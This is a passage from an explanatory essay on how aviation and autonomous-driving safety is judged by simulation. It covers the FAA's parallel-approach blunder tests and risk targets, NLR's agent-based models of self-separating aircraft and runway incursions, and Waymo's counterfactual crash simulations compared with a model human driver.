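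The team recorded a *test criterion violation* if the centres of the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. It also recorded when the controller spoke, when the crew began to turn and how the aircraft moved. The team aimed for about 200 blunders in each scenario.

That is a small sample. If 2 of 200 blunders end in a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 3.6%. The team therefore used the measured reactions in a Monte Carlo simulation of more than 100,000 blunders. FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998) describes the FAA's program for these simulations, which starts by fitting a smooth curve to each set of measured times. The curve includes a small chance of delays longer than any measured, because a small test is unlikely to include the slowest possible controller.

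For each simulated blunder, the computer randomly selects the positions and speeds of both aircraft and adds radar errors. It then randomly selects the controller's response time, the pilot's response time and the details of the escape manoeuvre, such as the bank angle. It calculates the distance between the aircraft 20 times per simulated second until they have passed each other.

With 100,000 runs and a violation rate of 1%, the 95% range shrinks to about 0.94% to 1.06%. But this range is calculated as if the fitted curves were exact. If the 200 original reactions were too fast, the simulation will produce a precise estimate that is too low.

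Drawing controller and pilot response times separately can also hide a connection between them. Suppose one controller in 20 and one pilot in 20 respond very slowly. Both delays would occur in one blunder in 400 if they were independent, but could occur in one in 20 if the same garbled radio call caused both. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's version of the simulation avoided part of this problem by using whole flight paths recorded in the simulators instead of separate pilot reaction times.

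The fast-time simulation, like an encounter model, can only recombine the behaviour someone has put into it, whereas real participants can do things the engineers didn't expect.

### From an accident target to a maximum violation rate

The programme's *target level of safety*, the highest accident rate it would accept, was one fatal accident per 25 million approaches. In the derivation Ozmore and DiMeo give, US airlines had two fatal accidents in an estimated 5 million precision approaches between 1983 and 1988, or one per 2.5 million. The analysts listed ten possible causes of an accident on approach, including a collision with an aircraft on the neighbouring path, and assigned each a tenth of that rate.

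The rate is estimated from only two accidents, so its 95% range runs from about an eighth of the estimate to 3.6 times it. The same method could therefore have produced a target anywhere from one in 200 million to one in 7 million. The analysts also split the risk equally between ten causes for convenience, a practice they borrowed from aircraft design rules. A regulator can still reasonably choose one in 25 million as a limit. But according to the FAA/EUROCONTROL paper, a new procedure that meets even a very strict target adds to the total risk unless it makes something else safer.

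To turn the target into a test criterion, the analysts worked out what has to happen for a blunder to end in a collision:

$$P(\text{accident}) = 2 \times P(B) \times P(W \mid B) \times P(A \mid W) \times P(V \mid A).$$

Here $B$ is a blunder, and $W$ is a *worst-case blunder*, a 30-degree turn by an aircraft that doesn't respond to the controller. $A$ means that this aircraft would also pass within 500 feet of another if nobody acted, which the programme called an *at risk* blunder. $V$ is a violation, which the analysts treated as a collision. The factor of 2 is there because each collision destroys two aircraft and so counts as two accidents.

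The lining up is a matter of geometry. If the other aircraft flies $r$ times as fast as the blundering one, and the blunder angle is $\theta$, a violation is possible only if the other aircraft starts within a stretch of its path of length

$$L = \frac{2R\sqrt{r^2 - 2r\cos\theta + 1}}{\sin\theta},$$

where $R$ is 500 feet. The distance between the runways doesn't appear in the formula. Moving the runways further apart gives everyone more time, but it doesn't make a blundering aircraft less likely to be lined up with another.

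For equal speeds and a 30-degree turn, $L$ is about 1,035 feet. With aircraft 3 nautical miles apart on each path, the chance of being lined up is about 1 in 18, close to the 1 in 17 that Massimini uses. His other values are one blunder per 2,000 approaches and one worst case per 100 blunders. The highest acceptable violation rate is then

$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{4 \times 10^{-8}}{2 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{17}} = 0.068.$$

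On these figures, an at-risk worst-case blunder happens once in 3.4 million approaches. If controllers and pilots fail to resolve 6.8% of these blunders, there is one collision in 50 million approaches, or one accident in 25 million, since each collision counts as two accidents.

The team could now compare the simulated violation rate with the 6.8% limit. The procedure met the target if the upper end of the confidence interval was below the limit, and failed if the observed rate was above it. If the limit fell between the observed rate and the upper end of the interval, the team needed the fast-time simulation to narrow the interval.

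### Three runways at Denver

Denver's new airport needed its own study because it is 5,431 feet above sea level. Aircraft approach faster at that height, so a blundering aircraft reaches the neighboring approach path sooner, and the aircraft on that path needs more room to turn away. The plan was to land three streams of aircraft at once, on runways 5,280 and 7,600 feet apart.

The first Denver test used ordinary digital displays. The FAA had planned to run it for three weeks but stopped on the third day, after 5 violations in 87 blunders. Not all of those blunders were at risk, so the violation rate among at-risk blunders must have been higher than 5.7%.

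The team then switched to the Final Monitor Aid, a colour display that exaggerates sideways movement and shows where each aircraft will be in ten seconds. It also sounds a voice alarm before an aircraft enters the no-transgression zone. Ten controllers and 60 pilots took part in the simulation, which covered 11,787 approaches. The working group had set four acceptance criteria.

| Criterion | Result with the new display |
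|---|---|
| Violations in no more than 2% of at-risk blunders | 2 of 186, or 1.1% |
| Few unnecessary break-offs or entries into the no-transgression zone | 17 break-offs in 8,927 normal approaches, no entries |
| Favourable judgement by controllers, observers and the working group | All judged the operation safe or acceptable |
| No more than one fatal accident per 25 million approaches | Met if 30-degree blunders are rarer than about 1 in 1,021 triple approaches |

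The first result depended on which violations counted. Eight conflicts had ended within 500 feet. The group excluded three because a keyboard operator flew the threatened aircraft, a rule it had set beforehand. It excluded another three as faults in the simulation. In one, a flight simulator appeared in the wrong place, and in another the blunder began after the run had ended. In the third, the blunder began less than 2 nautical miles from the runway, which the test plan didn't allow. Counting the three simulation faults would have put the violation rate at about 2.7%, above the goal. Excluding the first two of these faults seems fair, but a real aircraft could turn off course as close to the runway as the one in the third.

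One of the two remaining violations involved an unanswered radio call, a kind of failure that live participants can add to a simulation. About 11 seconds after the blunder began, a controller told the threatened crew to turn and descend. The crew didn't answer, and the controller went on to warn a second aircraft behind theirs. By the time he repeated the first instruction and the crew responded, the blundering aircraft had come within 500 feet. Observers noted that some simulator crews were using another airline's call sign, which may have made them miss calls. The test setup may therefore have contributed to the delay, but crews can also miss radio calls in real flights.

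For the fourth criterion, Ozmore and DiMeo solved the accident equation for the highest tolerable blunder rate. They set the violation rate at 4.9%, the upper end of the 99% confidence interval, and used a pessimistic 1 in 8 for the chance of being lined up, based on the largest speed difference in the simulation. The result was one 30-degree blunder per 1,021 triple approaches if one blunder in 100 was a worst case, and one per 10,210 if one in 10 was.

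FAA staff guessed that blunders might happen once or twice per 10,000 simultaneous approaches. That rate is well below the first limit but at or above the second. Ozmore and DiMeo acknowledged that the second limit might be close to the real blunder rate, but still considered the risk acceptable. The FAA approved the operation on the condition that Denver install the new displays.

### How often pilots really blunder

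The programme chose its blunder rate of one in 2,000 without having counted real blunders. According to Massimini, the analysts worked backwards from an earlier set of simulations, whose violation rates would meet the target as long as blunders were no more frequent than that, and everyone involved believed that real blunders were rarer. The 6.8% limit therefore partly reflects how well controllers had done in those earlier simulations.

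The supporting evidence was thin. Controllers at Chicago O'Hare said that "something" happened once or twice a year, in about 20,000 simultaneous approaches. In 1995 the FAA ordered the collection of blunder data, but no data came in and the FAA later cancelled the order.

*Analysis of safety performances for parallel approach operations with performance based navigation* (Förster, Fricke and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2010 investigation of a million flight tracks that found one blunder per 24,000 approaches, a twelfth of the assumed rate. The table applies the two-runway formula to both rates, with two values for the share of blunders that are worst cases.

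| Blunder rate | Highest acceptable violation rate if 1 blunder in 100 is a worst case | If 1 in 10 is a worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (assumed) | 6.8% | 0.68% |
| 1 in 24,000 (2010 data) | 82% | 8.2% |

If the original guess of one worst case in 100 is right, controllers could fail to resolve four out of five at-risk blunders and still meet the target. If that guess is ten times too low, they could fail to resolve at most 8.2%, slightly above the original limit of 6.8%. The newer data therefore allow for a tenfold error in the share of worst cases, but not a much larger one.

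Denver's margin is smaller. Since a triple approach involves three aircraft, one blunder per 24,000 approaches means one per 8,000 triple approaches, slightly more often than the one in 10,210 that Ozmore and DiMeo found tolerable in their pessimistic case. But the 2010 count includes any unexpected deviation that ordinary navigation error doesn't explain, and many may have been gentler than 30 degrees.

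The blunder angle is also a convention. The FAA has assumed 30 degrees since 1962, and airlines and unions agreed early in the programme that this was severe enough. But controllers have described turns of 90 degrees, which would take an aircraft across the gap about twice as fast once it had finished turning. The 500-foot criterion is conservative, because many aircraft that pass that close would not collide. The programme also used it to make some allowance for wake turbulence, which the simulations didn't model.

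The measured reaction times are probably too short. Denver's controllers faced about 14 blunders an hour, compared with one or two a year at O'Hare, so they knew that another was coming soon. Boeing's test pilots posed a similar problem because they knew which fault to expect. Observers reported that some Denver controllers seemed bored, but even they had a blunder every few minutes to keep them alert. Analysts can partly correct for this in the fast-time simulation by lengthening the average reaction time until the procedure no longer meets the target. They then know how much slower real controllers could be before the procedure misses the target, but not how slow they actually are.

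### Retests and closer runways

The programme rejected several procedures, some of which passed on a second attempt. In July 1994 it tested runways 3,000 feet apart, with one approach path angled outwards by 2.5 degrees. The violation rate was just over the limit. The team blamed poor training, since many controllers had taken short turns on unfamiliar equipment and pilots had not practised breaking off an approach. It improved the training, repeated the test in October 1995 and found no violations.

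Repeating a failed test gives a bad procedure another chance to pass by luck, but the team had found a plausible cause of the failure and changed it. The working group made similar training a condition of its recommendation. The result applies only to airports whose controllers and pilots have had that training.

Other standards stayed in force after failing a test. In 1990 the programme rejected runway pairs 4,300 feet apart with ordinary displays, because controllers didn't redirect aircraft in time. Morrow-Magyarits and Ozmore therefore recommend ordinary displays only for pairs at least 5,000 feet apart. But in 2006 Massimini still listed 4,300 feet with ordinary displays as the national minimum.

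The FAA set the 4,300-foot minimum in 1974, using measurements and experience from Atlanta, where the runways were 4,400 feet apart. MITRE's model didn't support the decision at the time, so MITRE recalibrated the model to agree with it. The recalibrated model's agreement was therefore not evidence that 4,300 feet was safe. A clean operating record also provides little evidence about the displays, because by the programme's figures, an airport with 20,000 simultaneous approaches a year would see an at-risk worst-case blunder about once in 170 years.

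Permitted spacings have since decreased for some operations. In 2006, three parallel runways had to be at least 4,300 feet apart for simultaneous approaches. By 2019, according to Förster and colleagues, the FAA's minimum was 3,400 feet for two or three runways, or 3,000 feet under additional requirements. A low blunder rate makes such spacings easier to justify because the target then allows a higher violation rate, but it doesn't give a controller more time once a blunder has begun.

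### Combining the two kinds of simulation in Europe

European airports follow the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual for parallel approaches, which also requires a no-transgression zone at least 2,000 feet wide and a controller to direct threatened aircraft to break off their approaches. The manual covers only pairs of runways. Until recently, controllers had to guide each aircraft onto its final path with a series of headings. An amendment now also lets aircraft join that path by flying a published route using their own navigation systems.

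Förster and colleagues, from the Technical University of Dresden and EUROCONTROL, used fast-time simulation to compare the two methods. They ran 1.7 million simulations of normal flights and 180 million of blunders. Their limits were one loss of the required separation per 100,000 approaches and one collision per 20 million.

That collision limit is less close to the FAA's than it looks because the two calculations count differently. The FAA doubles the collision probability because two aircraft are lost, whereas the European formula halves it because each event involves two approaches. For the same blunder rate and the same simulated violations, the FAA's figure would be four times as high.

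The European team modelled reaction times, aircraft movements and radar errors in much the same way as the FAA. For the stage before an aircraft joins its final path, the team assumed that neither the crew nor the controller would correct a blunder until the aircraft reached the no-transgression zone. This makes the estimate pessimistic, but it also means the result for that stage doesn't depend on how alert controllers were in a test.

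Human-in-the-loop simulations in Europe serve a different purpose. According to the FAA/EUROCONTROL paper, EUROCONTROL's experimental centre typically brings in 20 to 25 controllers to try out new routes, procedures and equipment, and measures their workload. The paper also describes a "simulation effect", in which controllers accept more traffic and do other things they wouldn't do at work. Their judgement that a procedure is workable should therefore be treated with some caution, and it can't establish a collision rate of one in 20 million.

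Förster and colleagues tried blunder rates from one in 10 to one in 100,000, and considered one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 the most realistic. Published routes were safer than controllers' headings, provided that the routes also lead to fewer blunders. The collision risk with published routes was more sensitive to where aircraft join the final path.

Airports can measure whether published routes reduce blunders. At one blunder per 24,000 approaches, a million approaches contain about 42 blunders. If published routes halved the rate, a second million would contain about 21, a large enough difference to detect.

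## Agent-based simulation of aircraft that keep themselves apart

On parallel approaches, a controller watches every aircraft and steps in when one strays. In 1995 RTCA, the American body that also writes standards for TCAS, proposed *free flight*, in which crews choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. Each aircraft broadcasts its position and velocity, and a computer on board detects conflicts and suggests ways to avoid them. A controller can handle only a limited number of aircraft, so free flight might allow many more to fly. It would also replace central control with many crews reacting to one another, which makes it the closest case in aviation to a population of interacting AI agents.

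*Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) describes two camps of researchers who both expected self-separation to make quiet airspace safer. One camp believed it could also handle far more traffic than Europe had, while the other thought it would be unsafe in such heavy traffic. Neither knew at what density it would fail. Testing it in crowded airspace would have been reckless, so researchers at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated it.

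### How TOPAZ builds a model

NLR's method, the Traffic Organization and Perturbation Analyzer (TOPAZ), starts with a list of hazards. Pilots, controllers and other experts brainstorm everything that could go wrong, and NLR has kept the results since 1995. *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis* (Blom, Stroeve and Bosse, 2013) reports that the collection had grown to more than 4,000 hazards, 525 of them distinct. Of these 525, 234 concern the performance of pilots or controllers, such as a pilot who confirms something without checking it.

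Analysts then model every human and technical *agent*, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. They build each agent from small linked state diagrams called Petri nets. An aircraft's separation computer, for example, can be working, failed or corrupted. A simulated pilot has a current goal, a memory of other pending goals, and a picture of the situation that may be wrong. The pilot can also switch from working carefully to working faster and making more errors.

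Wrong beliefs can spread from one agent to the next. Blom and colleagues compare this to a whispering game in which players pass on an altered sentence without noticing. The part of the model that represents such beliefs is involved in 41% of the hazards, more than any other part.

Analysts leave some hazards out of the simulation and estimate a correction for them afterwards. This correction can't reveal *emergent behaviour*, which arises from interactions between agents and doesn't appear in any agent alone. Blom and colleagues judged that TOPAZ's 13 building blocks could represent 58% of a sample of hazards well, and that adding 25 more would raise this to 92%. The 92% may be optimistic, because they reasoned through each hazard without running simulations and had used the same sample to choose the extra blocks.

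The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation that approaches the rare event in stages, like the subset simulation of automatic landings. At each stage, the computer continues copies of the runs in which aircraft come closest together. If one run in ten gets through each of eight stages, the event has a probability of one in 100 million.

### Free flight over the Mediterranean

Autonomous Mediterranean Free Flight was an early design that NLR assessed this way. Crews dealt only with conflicts close at hand, and nobody negotiated. The design relied on the computers making compatible suggestions. NLR simulated it at densities up to about 1.9 times the busiest European traffic of 2005 and found that it couldn't safely handle heavy traffic. At high density, its manoeuvres created almost as many conflicts as they solved.

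A simple calculation shows why that is so serious. Suppose that solving one conflict creates $k$ new ones on average. One initial conflict then leads to

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

conflicts in all. In quiet airspace, where $k$ might be 0.1, the total is about 1.1. If $k$ is 0.9, the total is 10, and if $k$ reaches 1, a cluster of conflicts can grow faster than the crews clear it. The design can therefore work well in quiet airspace and fail in busy airspace even if all the equipment works and every crew follows the rules. Simulating two aircraft at a time would never show this, because it takes a third aircraft to create the new conflict.

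### What iFly changed

The European research project iFly (2007–2011) designed a new version for three to six times the busiest traffic of 2005. In this design, aircraft broadcast their planned routes as well as their positions. In the simulated version, the computers look ten minutes ahead for conflicts between these plans. Aircraft closer to their destinations have higher priority, and the lowest-priority aircraft in a conflict must find a plan that stays clear of higher-priority aircraft for 15 minutes. Its change of route should therefore create new conflicts only with lower-priority aircraft, which must then adjust their own plans.

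If a crew can't find a clear route, it takes the least bad route and announces that it is handicapped, which raises its priority. If a conflict still exists three minutes ahead, the priorities no longer apply, and any crew that detects it must turn without waiting for the others.

Blom and Bakker's model of eight aircraft that keep themselves apart has 323 state diagrams and 164 parameters. The required separation was 3 nautical miles, and all the aircraft flew at the same height.

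| Simulated traffic | Result |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft flying head-on | Separation lost in 1 of 5,000 encounters |
| Eight aircraft all heading for the same point | Each aircraft lost separation in 1 of 1,000 encounters |
| Random traffic, 3 times the busiest of 2005 | No aircraft came within 2 nautical miles of another |
| Random traffic, 6 times the busiest of 2005 | One case of aircraft coming as close as 2 nautical miles |

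In the second scenario, each aircraft had seven others to avoid instead of one, but its chance of losing separation was only five times as high. In a later paper, *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*, Blom and Bakker call the interplay between planned routes and last-minute turns "remarkably positive emergent behaviour". Several features changed between the two designs, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. Shared plans and priorities are a plausible explanation because they directly address the Mediterranean design's problem.

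### A collision rate without simulated collisions

The random traffic produced no collisions, so Blom and Bakker couldn't estimate a collision rate from it. They expected the remaining risk to come from equipment failures, especially an overload of the radio frequency that all the aircraft use to broadcast. They simulated the traffic with the frequency overloaded from the start, then multiplied the resulting risk by an assumed overload probability of one in a million. For this calculation they used traffic at three times the 2005 level and raised the separation for last-minute turns to 5 nautical miles.

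Blom and Bakker compared their estimated risk with a target based on international guidance, which allows 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each of three directions of collision, or 15 in total. They divided this by four so that four times the traffic of the year 2000 would not mean more accidents. They then took two thirds of that figure, because the simulation covered only two of the three directions, which left a target of 2.5 per billion. The estimated risk was five times as high, about 12.5 per billion.

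Blom and Bakker still conclude that self-separation can safely handle three times the 2005 traffic, provided that either the shared radio failure is five times rarer than they assumed or a future collision avoidance system makes up the difference. Their abstract leaves out these conditions and states only that very high traffic can be accommodated safely.

The validation was also incomplete. With conflict resolution switched off, the simulated collision rates agreed with a standard formula for randomly moving aircraft, which checks the simulation's geometry but not the crews' behaviour. Only experts who had helped build the model reviewed it, and nobody had compared the agents with independent data. The model left out weather, climbs and descents. Every simulated aircraft carried the same software, and every crew cooperated.

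Blom and Bakker found that crews' response times had fairly little effect on the results, but they tested only crews that respond twice as fast as assumed. The 737 MAX accidents are a reason to test slower crews too. The simulations reasonably support the idea that coordination can stop conflicts from multiplying. They are much weaker evidence of the actual accident rate, because the estimated rate is directly proportional to an assumed failure probability.

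### A runway alert that usually came too late

NLR has also modelled aircraft taxiing across a runway that others are using for take-off. In *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation*, Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2009) studied a crew that misunderstands the situation and taxis towards such a runway. They wanted to know how much an automatic alert to the controller helps.

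Researchers later ran a million simulations in good visibility for each of 16 combinations, varying whether each of the two pilots and the controller watched the traffic and whether the alerts were on. With everyone watching and the alerts on, about one in 5,900 of these incursions ended in a collision. The table shows how much the risk rose with the alerts off.

| Who is watching the traffic | Risk without alerts, divided by risk with alerts |
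|---|---|
| Both pilots and the controller | 1.1 |
| The taxiing pilot and the controller | 6.5 |
| The taxiing pilot only | 46 |
| The controller only | 1.9 |
| Nobody | 4.2 |

With everyone watching, switching off the alerts raised the number of collisions from about 170 to about 187 per million, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An alert goes to the controller, who then has to radio the crews, and by then it is often too late for the taxiing aircraft to stop. The risk rose far more when the taxiing pilot wasn't watching, to at least 60 times that of the normal case. The alerts are still a useful backup, because they helped a lot when the pilot taking off wasn't watching. That pilot had more time to brake after a call from the controller.

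Under the official procedure, the controller notices the conflict first and warns the crews, but in the simulation the taxiing pilot sometimes noticed it before the controller. Earlier human-in-the-loop simulations of the same crossing had not revealed these patterns, which is understandable because the collisions are so rare. A team that staged 200 such incursions, the number the FAA aimed for in each of its parallel approach scenarios, could expect only 0.03 collisions. But the agent-based result depends on how often the simulated taxiing pilot looks up, and a real pilot who doesn't realise there is a runway ahead may look up less often.

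### Estimating the effect of every assumption

A model with so many parts will differ from reality in many ways. *Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk* (Everdij, Blom and Stroeve, 2006) sets out a method for estimating how much these differences affect the simulated risk. Analysts first list every assumption in the model and separate the numerical values from the other assumptions.

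For each numerical value, they estimate three quantities. The bias $b$ is the expected true value divided by the assumed one. The uncertainty $l$ is the factor by which the true value could plausibly lie above or below that expectation, with 95% confidence. The sensitivity $s$ is the percentage change in the risk when the value rises by 1%. For each of the other assumptions, experts estimate the probability $p$ that it is false, and the factor $q$ by which the risk would change if it were. The combined effects are

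$$B = \prod b^{s}, \qquad \Psi = \prod \left[1 + p(q-1)\right], \qquad U = \sqrt{\sum \left(|s| \ln l\right)^2}.$$

If the simulated risk is $R$, the 95% range for the true risk runs from $R\,\Psi B e^{-U}$ to $R\,\Psi B e^{U}$, and the expected true risk is $R\,\Psi B e^{U^2/8}$.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a simulation gives 10 accidents per billion flight hours and rests on three assumptions.

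| Assumption in the model | Experts' estimates | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots respond in 10 seconds | $b = 1.2$, $l = 1.5$, $s = 2$ | Multiply by 1.44, uncertain by a factor of 2.25 |
| Forty aircraft an hour | $b = 1$, $l = 2$, $s = 1$ | No bias, uncertain by a factor of 2 |
| Controllers have no conflict alert | $p = 0.8$, $q = 0.4$ | Multiply by 0.52 |

The biases multiply to $1.44 \times 0.52 \approx 0.75$, which moves the centre of the range to 7.5 accidents per billion hours. The two uncertainties give $U \approx 1.07$, or a factor of 2.9 in either direction. The 95% range is therefore about 2.6 to 21.8, and the expected risk is 8.6. If the target were 15, the simulated and expected risks would both meet it, but the top of the range would exceed it.

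Everdij and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical route with two streams of aircraft flying in opposite directions at the same height. They listed 162 assumptions, 89 of them numerical. Experts judged that about 80% of the numerical assumptions added negligible uncertainty, and the team ran extra simulations to study those that might matter more. In the original simulation, the streams had to be about 25 km apart to meet the safety target. After the team corrected for the assumptions, the expected risk at that distance was 3.5 times lower, partly because the model had left out the usual practice of separating opposite traffic by height.

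The team concluded that the streams might safely be 4 km closer. But the 95% range extended to 4.5 times the expected risk, so even at 25 km its upper end was about 1.3 times the target. If the range stayed as wide relative to the expected risk, moving the streams 4 km closer would raise that upper end to about 4.5 times the target.

The range is probably also too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty only in the numerical assumptions. In the invented example, there is a 20% chance that controllers have no alert. The top of the range would then be about 42 accidents per billion hours instead of 22. Everdij and colleagues leave this problem for future work. The method also treats errors in the numerical values as independent, and it can't correct for hazards missing from the list.

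### From research to safety guidance

Blom and Bakker intended iFly's results to help the aviation industry decide whether to invest in self-separation, and they recommended further research and validation. They didn't present the simulations as grounds for approving free flight over Europe. Some quiet regions of the world were already introducing forms of self-separation, but both camps agreed that it improved safety there.

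The method has been adopted more widely than the free flight proposal. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues note in *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* that agent-based risk modelling is part of SESAR's safety guidance. That guidance covers how to assess proposed changes to air traffic management, so including the method doesn't mean approving any particular operation. EUROCONTROL has paid for both CAVEAT and the tool used in the drone study.

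That study simulates air taxis and drones over an area of 24 by 16 km south of Paris. It argues that methods based on expert judgement and incident records are of limited use here, because operators have little experience of such traffic and few incidents to study. European rules require member states to assess the risk in an airspace before they designate it for drone services. Switzerland's aviation authority supplied a test case for a related kind of fast-time simulation, with drones and rescue helicopters over Zurich. The researchers estimated the chance of a collision without any records of past drone flights, so the estimate is hard to check.

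## Waymo's simulated miles, reconstructed crashes and model human driver

Waymo's robotaxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so outsiders can compare its simulations with real crashes, which isn't yet possible for air taxis over Paris. Waymo's best-known simulation figure is its total of more than 10 billion simulated miles by 2020. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 109 deaths over that distance. That would be enough miles to compare fatality rates if the simulation reproduced ordinary traffic with perfect accuracy, but the total doesn't show whether it did.

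### What a simulated mile contains

Waymo tests new software partly by replaying recorded driving with that software in control. If it replayed the same 10 million recorded miles with a thousand versions, the total would reach 10 billion simulated miles, but every situation would still come from 10 million miles of traffic, in which human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths on average.

Difficult situations add very little to a total of simulated miles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 simulated emergencies. If each covered a tenth of a mile, they would total only about 1,300 miles, but the set contains many more emergencies than a human driver meets in a lifetime.

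A simulation's accuracy is harder to judge than its mix of situations. When a test driver takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts these predicted collisions alongside the real ones. That is more candid than counting only real collisions, because a good test driver prevents most of the collisions that would otherwise have happened. But the further the simulated car departs from the recorded path, the more the result depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

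### Waymo's software in 72 fatal crashes

Waymo also simulates real crashes with its own software in place of one of the drivers, a method called *counterfactual simulation*. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Chandler lies largely within the area where Waymo first ran its driverless service. The researchers excluded crashes that lacked records, involved only vehicles unlike Waymo's, or happened on roads its software didn't cover, which left 72.

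An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the results or why. The team then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulated roles. In 52 of them, the software replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected action started the sequence, for example by running a red light. In the other 39, it replaced the *responder*, the driver who had to react.

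A careful car could avoid many of these crashes just by arriving after the other vehicle had gone, for example by keeping to the speed limit where the original driver had been speeding. The team therefore timed Waymo's car so that, if it didn't react, it would reach the point where the two paths crossed at the same moment as the other vehicle. The car started far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other vehicle. The software then drove normally, while the simulated other driver took no avoiding action, even if the real one had.

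In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for safe gaps. This mostly confirms that it follows traffic rules when its sensors work normally, though many people die because drivers break those rules. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes, or 82%. In three of the remaining seven, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crashes. In the other four, a vehicle turned left across its path, and the software reduced the severity of the crash.

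| Crash that still happened | Responder's impact speed, human → Waymo | Risk of serious injury, human → Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle turning from a side road | 43 → 35 mph | 48% → 37% |
| Oncoming car turning, first case | 51 → 29 mph | 29% → 12% |
| Oncoming car turning, second case | 39 → 13 mph | 11% → 0.7% |
| Oncoming car turning, third case | 42 → 24 mph | 29% → 13% |

The team ran each case five times and reported the worst result, but the runs hardly differed. All five used the same reconstruction and average sensor performance, and mostly left out surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the car avoided some of the crashes by small margins.

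The 82% covers only conflicts in which a human had already failed to avoid a crash, so it doesn't show how many fewer crashes Waymo's cars would have overall. Suppose drivers face 100,000 similar conflicts and crash in 1% of them because of random lapses in attention. An equally good driver, whose lapses come at other moments, would avoid about 990 of those 1,000 crashes but would crash in about 990 of the 99,000 conflicts that the original drivers handled without crashing. Real crashes aren't purely random, so the effect is smaller in practice. The study also can't include crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as one caused by a perception error no human would make.

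### A model driver who never looks away

A fairer comparison is with a *reference driver model*, a computational model of a human driver that replaces the original driver in the same conflicts. Waymo's is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, sleepy or distracted, so it is better than any real driver over a whole year of driving. Regulators use model drivers too, for example in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

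Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that the model begins timing a response when events start to contradict what the driver expected. People respond sooner when a surprise develops quickly, so NIEON's response time is a straight line fitted to recordings of real drivers:

$$T = a + b\,r,$$

where $r$ is how long the surprising event takes to develop. With invented values of $a = 0.5$ seconds and $b = 0.7$, the model would respond after 0.85 seconds if the event took half a second to develop, and after 1.9 seconds if it took two seconds. A smaller $a$ makes the model faster in every situation.

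Once the NIEON model responds, it can brake, brake and swerve left, or brake and swerve right. Kusano and colleagues simulate all three and keep the best result, which no human driver can do. Until the conflict begins, NIEON drives exactly as Waymo's car did, at the same speed and in the same position, so the comparison tests only the emergency response.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the Chandler crashes. The paper, published by SAE, the American engineering society, compares Waymo's software with NIEON in 16 conflicts.

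| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crash prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Crash made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| No improvement | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software left 7% of the original injury risk, less than half the 16% left by the model human driver. The software also had the lower risk in each of the 16 conflicts, but that is a very small sample. Each conflict accounts for about 6% of the original risk on average, so with one more crash of average severity, the software would have prevented about 87% of the risk instead of 93%. The difference in crashes prevented comes from two cases, and both would favour Waymo one time in four if the software and the model were equally good.

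The results are also older than their publication date, since Waymo announced the same percentages in 2022 for the software used in the 2021 study. The 16 conflicts match the 12 Chandler crashes that the software avoided with hard braking or steering, plus the four it made less severe. The software avoided another 20 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early, but these don't count in its favour in the comparison. By the same logic, approaching too fast wouldn't count against a car.

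### Thirteen thousand emergencies before a launch

Waymo also uses NIEON to set the pass mark for new software. Its collision avoidance testing programme simulates emergencies that other road users start, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents the programme as one of several kinds of scenario-based test.

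For the driverless launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo divided the 13,000 situations into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events, and it did. A predicted 1.5% chance of serious injury counts as a serious injury event for a child on foot, compared with 10% for an adult. Waymo doesn't weight the situations by how often they occur, so the result can't be turned into a crash rate.

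Waymo adjusts $a$ to set how fast NIEON responds. It uses a faster model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which is sensible because people on foot are easily hurt. Kusano and colleagues don't give either value of $a$, so readers can't tell how demanding the pass mark is.

The benchmark can also shift when the car changes. In one group of pedestrian situations, a new software version braked earlier and harder than the old one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions, but its result relative to NIEON barely changed, because the car's new behaviour also affected when NIEON began to respond. Waymo judged the new version more cautious and made no further changes. That judgment may well have been right, but an engineer who looked only at the comparison with NIEON would hardly have noticed the extra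 collisions.

To validate the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 of the situations on a test track before each launch. The simulation must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track, and the simulated car must usually be level with or ahead of the real one. These checks are useful because they push errors in the cautious direction. But the track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, since hitting a real vehicle would be dangerous, so they don't directly test conflicts with other vehicles, which make up 52% of the situations.

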